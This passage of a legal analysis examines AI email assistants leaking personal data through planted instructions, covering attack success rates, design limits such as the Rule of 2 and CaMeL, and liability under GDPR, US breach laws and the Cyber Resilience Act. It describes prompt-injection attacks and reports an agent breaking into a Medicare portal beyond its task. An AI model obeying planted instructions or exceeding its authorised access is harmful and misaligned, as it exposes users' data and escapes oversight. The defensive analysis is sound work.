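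How often planted instructions succeed also depends on what the assistant is doing. In February 2026 VentureBeat compared Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 across settings. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one attempt had succeeded by the 200th was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. Newer models do much better, but a single success rate for a model is a poor guide to the security of a particular product.

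Attackers can also try as often as they like. LLRX calculates that if each attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If a stranger sends one planted email to each of the 2,000 staff in version B, and each email has the 0.21 per cent chance of success from OpenAI's test, the chance that at least one mailbox leaks is about 98 per cent. This figure is only illustrative, because most attackers are probably less skilled than OpenAI's automated one and the attempts are not independent. Identical emails to the same model will tend to succeed or fail together, so a successful attack could leak many mailboxes at once.

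AI assistants can also leak data without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions, confusingly similar files and complicated permissions, though every task had a safe solution. Astra sent data where it should not have in 4.3 per cent of these tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 14.1 per cent. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates do not show how often the models leak data in ordinary office work.

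The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never make models fully resistant to planted instructions, according to the blog Superalign. OpenAI also expects to work on the problem for years. In a joint report quoted by LLRX, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, to start with low-risk tasks, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

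### How design can limit the damage

A developer can make it less likely that a stranger will fool the model, and can limit what happens if one does. The Frontier Model Forum recommends building fixed limits into the software around the model, where text in an email cannot change them.

The simplest limit is to give the assistant fewer permissions. Ana's assistant could open a tax return while answering a stranger's message, although it didn't need the return to do so. The AEPD recommends that the controller define which data an agent needs for each task, keep a list of approved services, and let elevated permissions expire. If the assistant had been limited to the current conversation, the stranger would have received very little.

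The AEPD also recommends a "Rule of 2", which security engineers first used for web browsers and later adapted to agents. Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should never have all three abilities that planted instructions depend on: taking in material from strangers, reading private data, and acting on its own, such as by sending messages.

The AEPD says nobody should allow an agent to answer email by itself, accept messages from anyone and have unrestricted access to sensitive information. Ana's assistant has this configuration. Under the rule, she could keep any two of these abilities. For instance, the assistant could read all her mail and draft replies for her to send. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum, because data protection law also requires a company to use no more data than it needs.

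A more elaborate design, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. A separate component checks whether the program may send that data out. A stranger's message can still contain false information, but it can't add a command to the program.

Asking the user before sending would probably have stopped Ana's leak, if the question had shown the unfamiliar address and the name of the attachment. The AEPD recommends human approval before irreversible actions, including sending messages, and an express action by the user before data goes to third parties. OpenAI tested its models with a written policy that told them when to pause for approval. In the office tests, the policy reduced wrongful disclosures by GPT-5.6 Sol from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent, but made practically no difference to Astra (4.3 per cent without it, 4.5 per cent with it). A written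 policy relies on the model to recognise when it should ask, unlike software that blocks every message to a new address until somebody approves it.

People can also approve requests without reading them, which the Frontier Model Forum warns may create only an illusion of oversight. The AEPD says that supervisors need enough time, information and authority to overrule the agent, and that their supervision cannot replace the controller's care in choosing and designing the system. So even if Ana had clicked "yes" on a vague question, her employer would still have to explain why the question was vague.

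Logs show what the assistant opened, which message led it to do so and where the data went, though they don't stop the first leak. That makes them the best evidence for a company that has to prove its security was adequate. But logs also contain personal data, which a careless company can leak. The AEPD therefore recommends keeping only what is needed for tracing and security, with fixed dates for deletion. It also recommends automatically stopping an agent when it suddenly opens or sends a large amount of data.

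*Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, calls the AEPD's guide the "current benchmark" and expects other regulators to take a similar approach. The guide is not binding, and the AEPD warns against adding measures without evidence that they work. Even so, a company that ignored the Rule of 2 after February 2026 would have trouble arguing that the measure was unknown.

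### Is a known weakness an excuse or a fault?

A company whose assistant obeyed planted instructions can argue that the weakness affects everyone and that even the best developers have not removed it. It can add that Article 32 of the GDPR refers to the state of the art, and that neither European nor American law requires the impossible. On this argument, a company that used a current model and tested it properly did what anyone could do. Product liability law has a similar argument, known as the development risk defence.

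This argument is sound but incomplete. A court should not find a company at fault merely because its model obeyed a cleverly worded email. But the state of the art also includes techniques that limit the damage, and most are old and cheap. A company may not know how to make its model resist every planted instruction, but that does not explain why the assistant could send a tax return to an unknown address without asking the user.

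The opposite argument is that the company was at fault for releasing the assistant at all, because it knew that strangers could sometimes take control and still gave the assistant a mailbox and the ability to send email. The *Wyndham* decision gives this argument some support, since earlier attacks should have put the hotel group on notice. An assistant's provider knows about the weakness even sooner, before the first customer signs up. On this view, the company is in breach from the first day of use, and a regulator would not need to wait for a leak.

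Taken literally, this goes too far. Employees also fall for fraudulent emails, and nobody thinks it negligent to give them a mailbox. Article 32 and the American unfairness test both leave room to consider how useful assistants are. The comparison with employees is imperfect, though, because one planted email could work on thousands of copies of the same assistant at once. The objection is also much weaker for a company that gave the assistant all three abilities without adding safeguards.

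It is better to ask whether an affordable measure would have prevented this leak, and who could have applied it. One example is requiring users to confirm messages before the assistant sends them. If each of the 2,000 employees in version B approved ten messages a day, at five seconds each, this would take about 28 hours a day across the company, or less than 0.2 per cent of its working time. Asking only about new addresses or attachments would take less time, and people would be more likely to read the question. An employer would find it hard to call this too expensive when a single mailbox can contain health records and tax returns.

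In version B, the answer also depends on how the provider and the employer divided the work:

| Measure | What the provider controls | What the employer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Whether the product offers limits by folder, date or task | Which mailboxes and folders the assistant may open |
| Separation of the three abilities | Whether the part that reads strangers' mail can also send | Whether to switch on automatic sending |
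| Confirmation before sending | Whether the software enforces it and what the question shows | Whether staff may turn it off |
| Logs | What the software records | How long to keep the records and who checks them |

Suppose the provider offered an enforced confirmation step and the employer switched it off to save time. The employer then can't use the unsolved weakness as a defence, because it removed the protection against it. The provider has a good defence under Article 32, unless its other security was poor.

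If the provider never built such a step, it is probably in breach of its own duty as a processor. The employer may also be liable, because it had to choose a processor with sufficient guarantees and could have refused to turn on automatic sending. If the product did not give it that choice, it could have bought a different one or kept the assistant away from mailboxes.

The hardest case is one where both companies took all these precautions and the stranger still succeeded, perhaps by making a dangerous message look ordinary enough for Ana to approve. The companies would have a strong argument that nobody can stop every attack, and they might be able to prove that their security was appropriate. A court could still be stricter, because none of the decisions above concerned a program that takes commands from strangers.

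The level of security that counts as adequate will also change. OpenAI's published failure rate for planted instructions fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent within a few months. A provider that kept an old model to save money would find it increasingly hard to claim that it had followed the state of the art. The employer should therefore review the product regularly, as the AEPD advises for updates and contract terms.

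### The Cyber Resilience Act

The GDPR regulates companies that use personal data. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the makers of software and connected devices, even if they don't handle personal data themselves. It entered into force in December 2024. A duty to report some security problems began in September 2026, and the main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act requires manufacturers to assess a product's security risks and design it accordingly. Products must have secure default settings, protect data from unauthorised access, process no more data than necessary and limit the effects of an incident. Manufacturers must also fix weaknesses through security updates. Several of these requirements closely match the measures that would have limited Ana's leak. A manufacturer that breaks the requirements can be fined up to 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of its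 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act requires manufacturers to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", which could cause trouble for every maker of an email assistant because planted instructions exploit a widely known weakness. Read literally, the requirement might prohibit any assistant that reads email from strangers. Manufacturers will reply that it depends on the product's risk assessment, and that a general limitation of language models differs from a specific flaw a company has left unrepaired. The manufacturers' reading seems more likely, because the Act elsewhere expects them to reduce the impact of incidents, which would be pointless if products had to be invulnerable. But a specific trick that researchers have reported, and that the manufacturer could block, would be a known vulnerability on either reading.

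If Ana's subscription in version A comes with a phone app, the Act covers the app and the servers the app needs. The Act probably would not cover an assistant that the employer in version B uses only through a web browser, because the Act generally leaves pure online services to other EU rules. It also exempts free software that its developers do not supply commercially, which probably includes the program in version C.

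## When must a leak be reported, and by whom?

A company that took every sensible precaution may still have to report a leak, because the duty to report depends on what happened to the data and how much harm could follow. People who know about a leak can warn their bank or decide to sue. Ana found out because she lost 300 dollars. Her brother lost no money and has never dealt with the provider, so he will probably find out only if the law requires someone to tell him.

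### What counts as a breach under the GDPR

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, so a breach can result from a badly configured server, a software bug, or an assistant that follows a stranger's planted instructions.

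It is harder to say whether an assistant's own misjudgement counts as a breach. European regulators treat it as a breach when an employee emails a medical file to the wrong address, and there is no obvious reason to treat the same mistake differently when an assistant makes it. But if Meta had designed Muse to give any buyer the pickup address once they agreed on a price, Muse would have disclosed Matt Robb's address as Meta intended. That might break other parts of the GDPR, but it would be hard to call it a security failure. Oddly, a provider with loose rules about sharing could then have fewer breaches to report than one with strict rules.

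The controller must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report, and the regulator can ask to see it.

### When the 72 hours begin

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The notice describes what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and what the controller is doing about them. A controller that doesn't know all this yet can send the information in stages. The UK has the same rule, and notices there go to the ICO.

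Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a controller is aware of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly before that point. If an outsider shows the company the leaked data, the company is aware at once.

Leaks through an assistant can be hard to notice. The email to the stranger came from Ana's own account and looks like any other message she sent, so the provider in version A might learn about it only when she complains about the fraud. A log entry that nobody has read probably doesn't make a company aware of a breach. But the GDPR expects companies to be able to detect breaches promptly, so a provider that never checks its logs may have to admit to poor security to defend a late report.

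In version B, the provider is a processor and must tell the employer without undue delay, though Article 33 sets no number of hours. According to the Board, the controller becomes aware when the processor informs it. If the provider's engineers find the forwarded email on Monday morning and tell the employer on Tuesday morning, the employer has until Friday morning to notify the authority. If the provider waits three weeks, the employer's 72 hours haven't started, but the provider has probably broken its own duty. Employers therefore often put a fixed limit, such as 24 or 48 hours, in the contract.

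The same flaw may affect many employers, and each is a separate controller that must make its own report. Under the Board's guidelines, the provider may send the notices for employers that have authorised it, but those employers remain legally responsible.

### Who has to tell Ana and her brother

If a breach is likely to result in a high risk to people, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them directly, in plain language and without undue delay. The controller doesn't have to tell them if the data was unreadable, for example because it was encrypted, or if the controller has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead.

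Ana's leak clearly meets the high-risk test. The stranger has her tax return and has apparently already used it for fraud, and the message about her brother is health data. The provider could argue that the high risk had gone if it had recalled both emails before the stranger opened them, but it was too late. In version A, the provider must write to Ana and her brother. His address is probably in the leaked message, so the provider can hardly claim that it can't reach him. In version B, the employer must write to both of them, so the brother gets a letter about his illness from a company he has no connection with.

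In version C, the brother depends on Ana to tell him about the leak. Probably nobody is legally required to tell him, since Ana is likely exempt from the GDPR and the company that supplied the model had no breach of its own to report.

### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

The best-known European case about an unreported leak from an AI service concerns a ChatGPT bug on 20 March 2023. A fault in an open-source program that ChatGPT used to store temporary data let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, the first message of a new conversation. For about nine hours, it may also have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers active at the time, including names, addresses and the last four digits of their cards. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, announced the fault and contacted the affected subscribers. The fault affected 440 users in Italy.

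OpenAI did not notify the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, which acted after reading about the fault in the press. On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and on 11 April it suspended the ban in return for a list of changes. It opened formal proceedings in January 2024. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros, partly for failing to notify it of the breach. The fine also covered four other findings: OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training its models, had told people too little about how it used their data, had no system to check users' ages, and had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

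On 18 March 2026, Rome's ordinary court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the Garante's whole decision on the ground that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The court did not consider whether OpenAI should have reported the fault.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, a company with a main office in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator about processing that affects people in several countries. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that were complete before that date, and had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first regulator has already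 taken its final decision. The court added that the Garante's approach would require a judge to decide what kind of infringement had occurred before knowing which regulator could act.

The court's reading gives companies one regulator and one decision, which is the purpose of the one-stop shop. It also lets a company change its regulator during an investigation by opening an office elsewhere.

The judgment leaves open whether OpenAI had to report the breach. OpenAI had separately challenged the finding on the unreported breach, but the court did not need to reach that argument. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take over the allegations and mentions no appeal. As of early December 2026, more than three years after the fault, there appears to be no published appeal or Irish decision.

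The case also shows how awkward the rules are for a company with no office in the EU. Under the Board's guidelines, such a company must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live, which could mean 27 notices in 72 hours. The Board adopted that wording on 28 March 2023, eight days after the fault, so OpenAI could argue that its duty was less clear at the time.

### The proposal to relax the European rules

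In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. Controllers would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 (LexBlog, 2025). The European Data Protection Board would write a common form. Companies would also use a single portal for reports they now make separately under the GDPR and the EU's cybersecurity laws, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

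None of this is law yet, so the 72-hour limit and the lower threshold still apply. Member state governments, meeting as the Council, worked through five compromise texts in the first half of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council prefers a reporting point in each member state to a single EU portal. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that there would be an information point at EU level.

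The Council and the Parliament can begin negotiating only when the Parliament has its own position. Two of its committees share responsibility for the proposal, and members have submitted more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy rules, which the campaign group noyb analysed in *Ranking* (2026). In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's talks had stopped because of disagreements inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP. National leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, but the EU will almost certainly miss that date.

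Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), welcomed the longer deadline but thought it would make very little difference to most companies, since first reports are vague anyway. That seems right, because employers in version B would have until Saturday instead of Friday to send a first notice with little detail.

The higher threshold matters more. A company must now report a leak to the regulator unless a risk is unlikely, but under the proposal it would have to report only if a high risk is likely. Ana's leak would still have to be reported. The ChatGPT fault might not, because OpenAI could argue that chat titles and the last four digits of a card don't put anyone at high risk. The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes in their joint opinion of February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, so industry is not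 alone in wanting them. Regulators with fewer minor notices to read could spend more time on serious ones. But the company would decide whether the risk is high, usually within days and with incomplete information, and the regulator might never learn about a leak that the company underestimated.

### What American state laws cover

The United States has no general federal law on reporting leaks of personal data. California passed the first state law in 2002, and all 50 states now have one, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The law that applies generally depends on where the affected person lives, so a company that leaks the data of people in New York and Ohio might have to follow a different law for each state.

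Most of these laws protect only certain types of data. New York's list, set out in the New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025), includes Social Security numbers, driving licence numbers, some bank and card details, biometric data, medical information and health insurance details, when the data can be linked to an identifiable person. It also includes a username or email address together with a password. The law does not cover encrypted data unless the key has leaked too. California's list is similar.

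The laws also differ on what must happen to the data before notice is required. California requires "unauthorized acquisition", which means roughly that someone obtained the data. In New York, unauthorised access is enough, and a business may look for signs that someone viewed the information. This matters when a storage container such as 302.ai's is open to the internet. If the logs show that a stranger opened a file but did not download it, New York's law would probably require notice and California's might not.

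Since January 2026, a business has had to tell affected Californians about a breach within 30 days of discovering it. According to Pillsbury, it may take longer if the police need the delay, or if it needs time to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems. The second exception could give an AI assistant's provider extra time, because finding out which of 100,000 mailboxes a flaw affected can take weeks. A business that notifies more than 500 Californians must also send a sample of the letter to the state's attorney general within 15 days.

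New York also sets a 30-day limit, with an exception only for the police. A business that notifies even one resident must also inform the attorney general, the state police and the department of state. If it breaks the law knowingly or recklessly, a court can fine it the greater of 5,000 dollars or up to 20 dollars per missing notice, with the second amount capped at 250,000 dollars. If the provider in version A knowingly failed to tell 100,000 New Yorkers, the cap would reduce a fine of 20 dollars each from 2 million dollars to 250,000 dollars. The attorney general can also ask the court to make the business cover losses people suffered because they weren't told.

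### Does a leaked conversation count?

No state's list of covered data includes conversations or email as a category, so a leaked chat is covered only if it contains something on the list. If strangers read what a user told an assistant about an affair, a plan to leave a job or a quarrel with a neighbour, the company would usually have no duty under these laws to tell the user. In Europe, the GDPR would cover the same chat, because its reporting duty has no such list.

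The company also has to search the leaked text to find out whether it must send any notification letters. Social Security numbers have their own column in a customer database, but they may be anywhere in thousands of chats, and a description of an illness may use no medical terms.

Ana's tax return is an easy case because it contains her name and Social Security number, but the message about her brother is harder. New York's definition of medical information covers a person's medical history, physical or mental state, and treatment or diagnosis "by a health care professional". The more natural reading is that the quoted phrase applies only to treatment and diagnosis, so "he has been very ill since March" counts as a description of a physical condition. The company could argue that the phrase applies to the whole list, which would exclude an email from a relative. The message must also identify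 the brother. It does if he wrote it himself, because his name or address will be at the top. If Ana's mother wrote it and referred only to "your brother", the company could argue that a stranger wouldn't know who he was, but that argument is weak when the stranger also has Ana's tax return, with her surname on it.

A person or business that "owns or licenses" the data must send the letters. A business that only maintains the data has to tell the owner immediately, and within 30 days at the latest. In version B, the employer would notify Ana and her brother, and the provider would notify the employer, much as in Europe. Version A is less clear. The provider can argue that Ana owns her mail and the provider only maintains it, in which case it must tell Ana but not her brother. But many providers' terms of service give them a licence to use customers' content, and a provider with such terms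 would struggle to deny that it licenses the data. In version C, nobody has to report the leak, because it came from Ana's laptop and New York's definition of a breach covers only information "maintained by a business".

### Can software be an "employee or agent"?

Under New York law, there is no breach when "an employee or agent of the business" obtains private information in good faith and for the business's purposes, as long as the information is not misused or passed on without authority. California has a similar exception. It spares companies from having to notify customers whenever an employee opens the wrong file. Since companies now sell software as "agents", one could ask whether the exception also covers an AI assistant that opens the wrong file.

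Legislators almost certainly had people and firms in mind when they wrote "agent". In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another and owes duties to them. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, says that a computer program can't be an agent. A court might still read the word more broadly in a statute about computer security, but it would have to ignore the word's well-established legal meaning.

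Whether the assistant counts as an agent probably makes little difference in practice. If it is an agent, the exception covers its reading of the company's files. If it is not, it is a tool, and no unauthorised person sees the files when the company's own tool reads them. Ana's leak is a breach in either case, because the assistant sent the data outside the company and a stranger now has it.

The exception is more useful for leaks inside a company. Suppose the assistant in version B answers Ana's question about holiday dates by quoting an email about a colleague's diagnosis. Ana is a human employee who received the information in good faith while doing her job, so if she keeps it to herself, New York's law probably does not require the employer to tell the colleague. Under the GDPR, the employer would have to notify the regulator of this unauthorised disclosure unless it was unlikely to put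 the colleague at risk.

New York has a second exception, for an "inadvertent disclosure by persons authorized to access private information" that is unlikely to lead to misuse or financial harm. It might cover an assistant that sends a document to the wrong client, who deletes it. The company would still have to argue that it made the disclosure itself, since the assistant is not a person. The company must also put its reasoning in writing, keep that record for five years, and send it to the attorney general if the incident affects more than 500 New Yorkers. The exception does not apply in Ana's case because the stranger has already defrauded her.

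### Health records under federal law

Two federal rules apply to health data. Under the medical privacy law HIPAA, a hospital or health insurer that uses an assistant that leaks patients' records must tell those patients within 60 days. Suppliers must report leaks to the hospital or insurer they work for.

The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule covers many health apps and similar services outside HIPAA. It applies to companies that offer a "personal health record", an electronic record that can draw health information from several sources and that is managed by or mainly for the person it describes. The company must tell that person about a breach within 60 days, and must notify the FTC at the same time if the breach affects 500 or more people. A disclosure that the person did not authorise counts as a breach, even if no one hacked the company.

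An assistant that gathers a user's test results from different clinics and fitness devices fits this description well. Ana's email assistant can also draw on several sources, but it does not offer her a health record. Her brother's position is even weaker, because nobody manages her mailbox for him. The federal rule probably does not cover him, so New York's definition of medical information matters more.

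### Duties that do not depend on personal data

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. The duty applies even to products already on sale. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

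If the provider in version A supplies a phone app, Ana's leak could trigger this duty. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a stranger has exploited one. But every language model is open to planted instructions to some degree, so if each successful email counted as a new exploited vulnerability, providers would be reporting constantly. It makes more sense to report each specific trick that works on a product and that the provider can block, but this isn't in the Act, and providers will need guidance. The Act excludes weaknesses that researchers find through good-faith testing, so demonstrations like those on AI browsers would not need a report.

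An incident in Australia shows why reporting duties may be necessary. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI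 sent the email.

OpenAI said the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, other personal information or passwords. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government also had no evidence of this when it announced the incident on 24 September, though its investigation was still under way. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and the use of a general mailbox.

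As far as anyone knows, no user's data leaked in the incident. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency, including 29 days after its own security team had recorded the incident. If the GDPR's 72-hour limit had applied from 12 August, the notice would have been due on 15 August. But the GDPR's reporting duty covers only personal data, as do the American state laws and Australia's own reporting scheme, so none of them requires a report when an agent breaks into a government server and finds only program files.

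Even if the agent had found patients' records, a second gap would have remained, because OpenAI had no clear duty to report the break-in. Breach laws put that duty on the organisation that holds the data, on the assumption that the intruder is a criminal who will never come forward. Here the intruder was OpenAI's agent, and OpenAI knew about the break-in weeks before Services Australia, which could not report what it hadn't noticed. One could argue that a company whose agent obtains personal data becomes a controller of it under the GDPR, but Article 33 is plainly written for a controller whose own security has failed. The Cyber Resilience Act would not have required a report, because it covers weaknesses in a manufacturer's own products, and OpenAI had found one in somebody else's server.

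The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection, so a model that leaked thousands of mailboxes might qualify, though the leak of Ana's single mailbox probably would not. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare incident would probably not have qualified.

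## What can the person whose data leaked recover in Europe?

Ana's brother has to claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles anyone who suffers damage because of an infringement to compensation from the controller or processor. A letter about the leak or a regulator's fine doesn't compensate him.

### What a claimant has to show

A claim for compensation requires an infringement of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed this in May 2023 in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings. One man, upset that it had linked him to a particular party, asked for 1,000 euros. The Court held that an infringement alone does not entitle a person to compensation, so he had to show that it had caused him damage.

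When an assistant leaks data, it isn't obvious what the infringement is. In VB's case against the Bulgarian revenue agency, criminals had broken in, so the agency had infringed the GDPR only if its security was inadequate. In the CJEU's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), a recruiter at a German bank meant to tell a job applicant that the bank could not meet his salary expectations, but sent the message to one of the applicant's former colleagues by mistake. The German courts treated the sending itself as unlawful because the applicant had not agreed to it, so they did not have to examine the bank's security.

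Ana's leak resembles both cases, since a stranger attacked the assistant but the company's own software sent the email. If a court follows the Bulgarian case, the company can avoid liability by proving that its security was adequate. If it follows the bank's case, Ana can prove an infringement by producing the email, and the company must rely on the exemption discussed below. The Bulgarian case seems the better match for planted instructions, while the bank's case fits an assistant that misjudges what to share, as Muse did with Matt Robb's address.

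Ana must also show that the fraud came from this leak, not an older one. The Court has accepted that a claimant's own conduct can break the causal link if it was the decisive cause of the damage. A provider might therefore argue that Ana chose to let the assistant send email by itself. That argument is weak if the provider designed and offered the setting, and it does not apply to her brother's claim.

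### Can a company blame its assistant?

Under Article 82(3), a company escapes liability if it proves it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The leading case on staff errors is the CJEU's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024). A German lawyer had told juris, a legal database company, to stop using his data for marketing, but it kept sending him leaflets. Juris replied that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee had not followed instructions.

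The Court rejected this defence. A controller must make sure its employees apply its instructions correctly, so proving that it gave good instructions is not enough. It must prove that no breach of its own data protection duties caused the damage. The Court reasoned that the right to compensation would mean little if a company could avoid liability by blaming one careless employee.

A company whose assistant leaked data might argue that it is in a better position than juris was. An employee can understand an instruction and choose to ignore it, while a language model may fail in ways that nobody can predict or fully prevent. The judgment also concerned people acting under the controller's authority, not software.

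This probably doesn't help the company. If it is liable for an employee it trained and instructed properly, it is hard to see why it should be less liable for a tool it selected, configured and connected to a mailbox. The behaviour also wasn't really unexpected, given the failure rates developers publish. The argument is stronger if nobody had seen that kind of failure before. Even then, the company would win on the ground that its precautions were appropriate, and the assistant's surprising behaviour would only be part of the evidence. The Court has not yet decided a case about an AI assistant.

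### Which kinds of harm count

Ana's 300-dollar loss is material damage and easy to measure. Most people whose data leak lose no money, so the value of Article 82 depends mainly on compensation for non-material damage, such as distress.

National courts may not require non-material damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness, as *Österreichische Post* established. In VB's case, the Court accepted that fear of future misuse can be damage if the fear is well founded in the circumstances. A purely hypothetical risk is not enough. When a German shop gave one customer's paperwork to another and got it back within half an hour, the Court held that the first customer could not claim for fear of misuse if nobody had read the paperwork.

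In a June 2024 case close to Ana's, a German tax consultancy had posted a couple's tax return to their old address, where the new residents opened the envelope. The Court held that the couple had to prove their fear and its negative consequences, but not that anyone had misused or passed on the data.

In *Quirin Privatbank*, the Court added that ordinary feelings such as annoyance can be enough, but the applicant still had to show that he felt this way because of the misdirected message. In March 2026, in a dispute between an optician and a newsletter subscriber, the Court repeated that merely alleging fear does not entitle someone to compensation. It would therefore help the brother to keep evidence of how he felt, such as messages to Ana from the days after the leak or a note from his doctor.

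### Is losing control of data a harm in itself?

In its leading case, decided in November 2024, the German Federal Court of Justice held that a Facebook user who had lost control of his data had suffered damage, even if nothing else had happened to him. Strangers had used the site's contact search to match phone numbers to profiles, and in 2021 data about some 533 million users appeared online. The court suggested that about 100 euros in compensation might be appropriate.

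The German court went further in November 2025, in a case about a music streaming service described in Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026). Hackers had offered the names and email addresses of the service's users for sale. One user's email address had appeared in earlier leaks, so the service argued that he had no control left to lose. The court disagreed and said that earlier leaks could affect only the amount of damages.

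Clyde & Co considers this a misreading of EU law because in *Quirin Privatbank* the CJEU described fear and annoyance as damage "caused by" a loss of control, which suggests that the loss of control is not itself the damage. But the CJEU said in the same judgment that a claimant need not show any further tangible consequences, so the German court's reading isn't unreasonable. A court in Erfurt has asked the CJEU to settle the point (C-273/25), and the case was still pending in February 2026.

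Lower courts in Germany have not all followed the Federal Court. In March 2026 a regional appeal court refused compensation for unwanted marketing, according to Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026). The court found no loss of control where the data were already public or misuse was not a realistic risk. Allnutt and Becker (2026) also report decisions for and against claimants across Europe.

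After attackers stole data about 1.2 million people from Latvia's road traffic agency, CJEU judge Ineta Ziemele told Latvian television that all of them could claim compensation for moral harm without waiting for the data to be misused, according to Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026). At 100 euros each, their claims would total 120 million euros. Her remarks do not bind any court, and they are hard to reconcile with judgments that require each claimant to prove damage.

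This dispute hardly matters for Ana, because the stranger has already used her tax return. It matters more for her brother, who might be unable to prove distress but has certainly lost control of information about his health.

### How much courts award

The GDPR has no scale of compensation, so each country applies its own rules. The sums below come from the EU and England.

| What happened | Court | Sum |
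|---|---|---|
| Strangers collected a Facebook user's phone number and profile data | German Federal Court of Justice, 2024 | About 100 euros, as a guide for loss of control alone |
| Prosecutors told a member of the public about the progress of an investigation into a politician | English High Court, 2022 | 250 pounds |
| A bank sent a job applicant's salary message to someone else | Darmstadt Regional Court, 2020 | 1,000 euros, overturned on appeal |
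| Managers showed a worker's colleagues security camera footage of him | Irish Circuit Court, 2023 | 2,000 euros |
| Attackers copied a customer's identity and bank details from an online investment company | Munich Regional Court, 2021 | 2,500 euros |
| The Home Office put asylum seekers' details online by mistake | English High Court, 2016 | 2,500 to 12,500 pounds each |

These cases suggest that awards rise with the sensitivity of the data and with what the claimant can prove, though they are not a representative sample and several predate the CJEU's main judgments on damage. The applicant in the bank's case lost his 1,000 euro award on appeal because the court found no evidence of specific harm and did not accept humiliation as damage. The second reason no longer holds under the CJEU's later case law.

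The company's degree of fault does not affect the amount of compensation. In *GP v juris* the Court explained that Article 82 exists to compensate people and that fines serve to punish. Ana's brother would therefore receive the same amount from a provider that ignored every warning as from one that made a small mistake. A court may accept an apology in place of money if national law allows it and the apology fully makes up for the harm.

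### One company pays, then recovers a share

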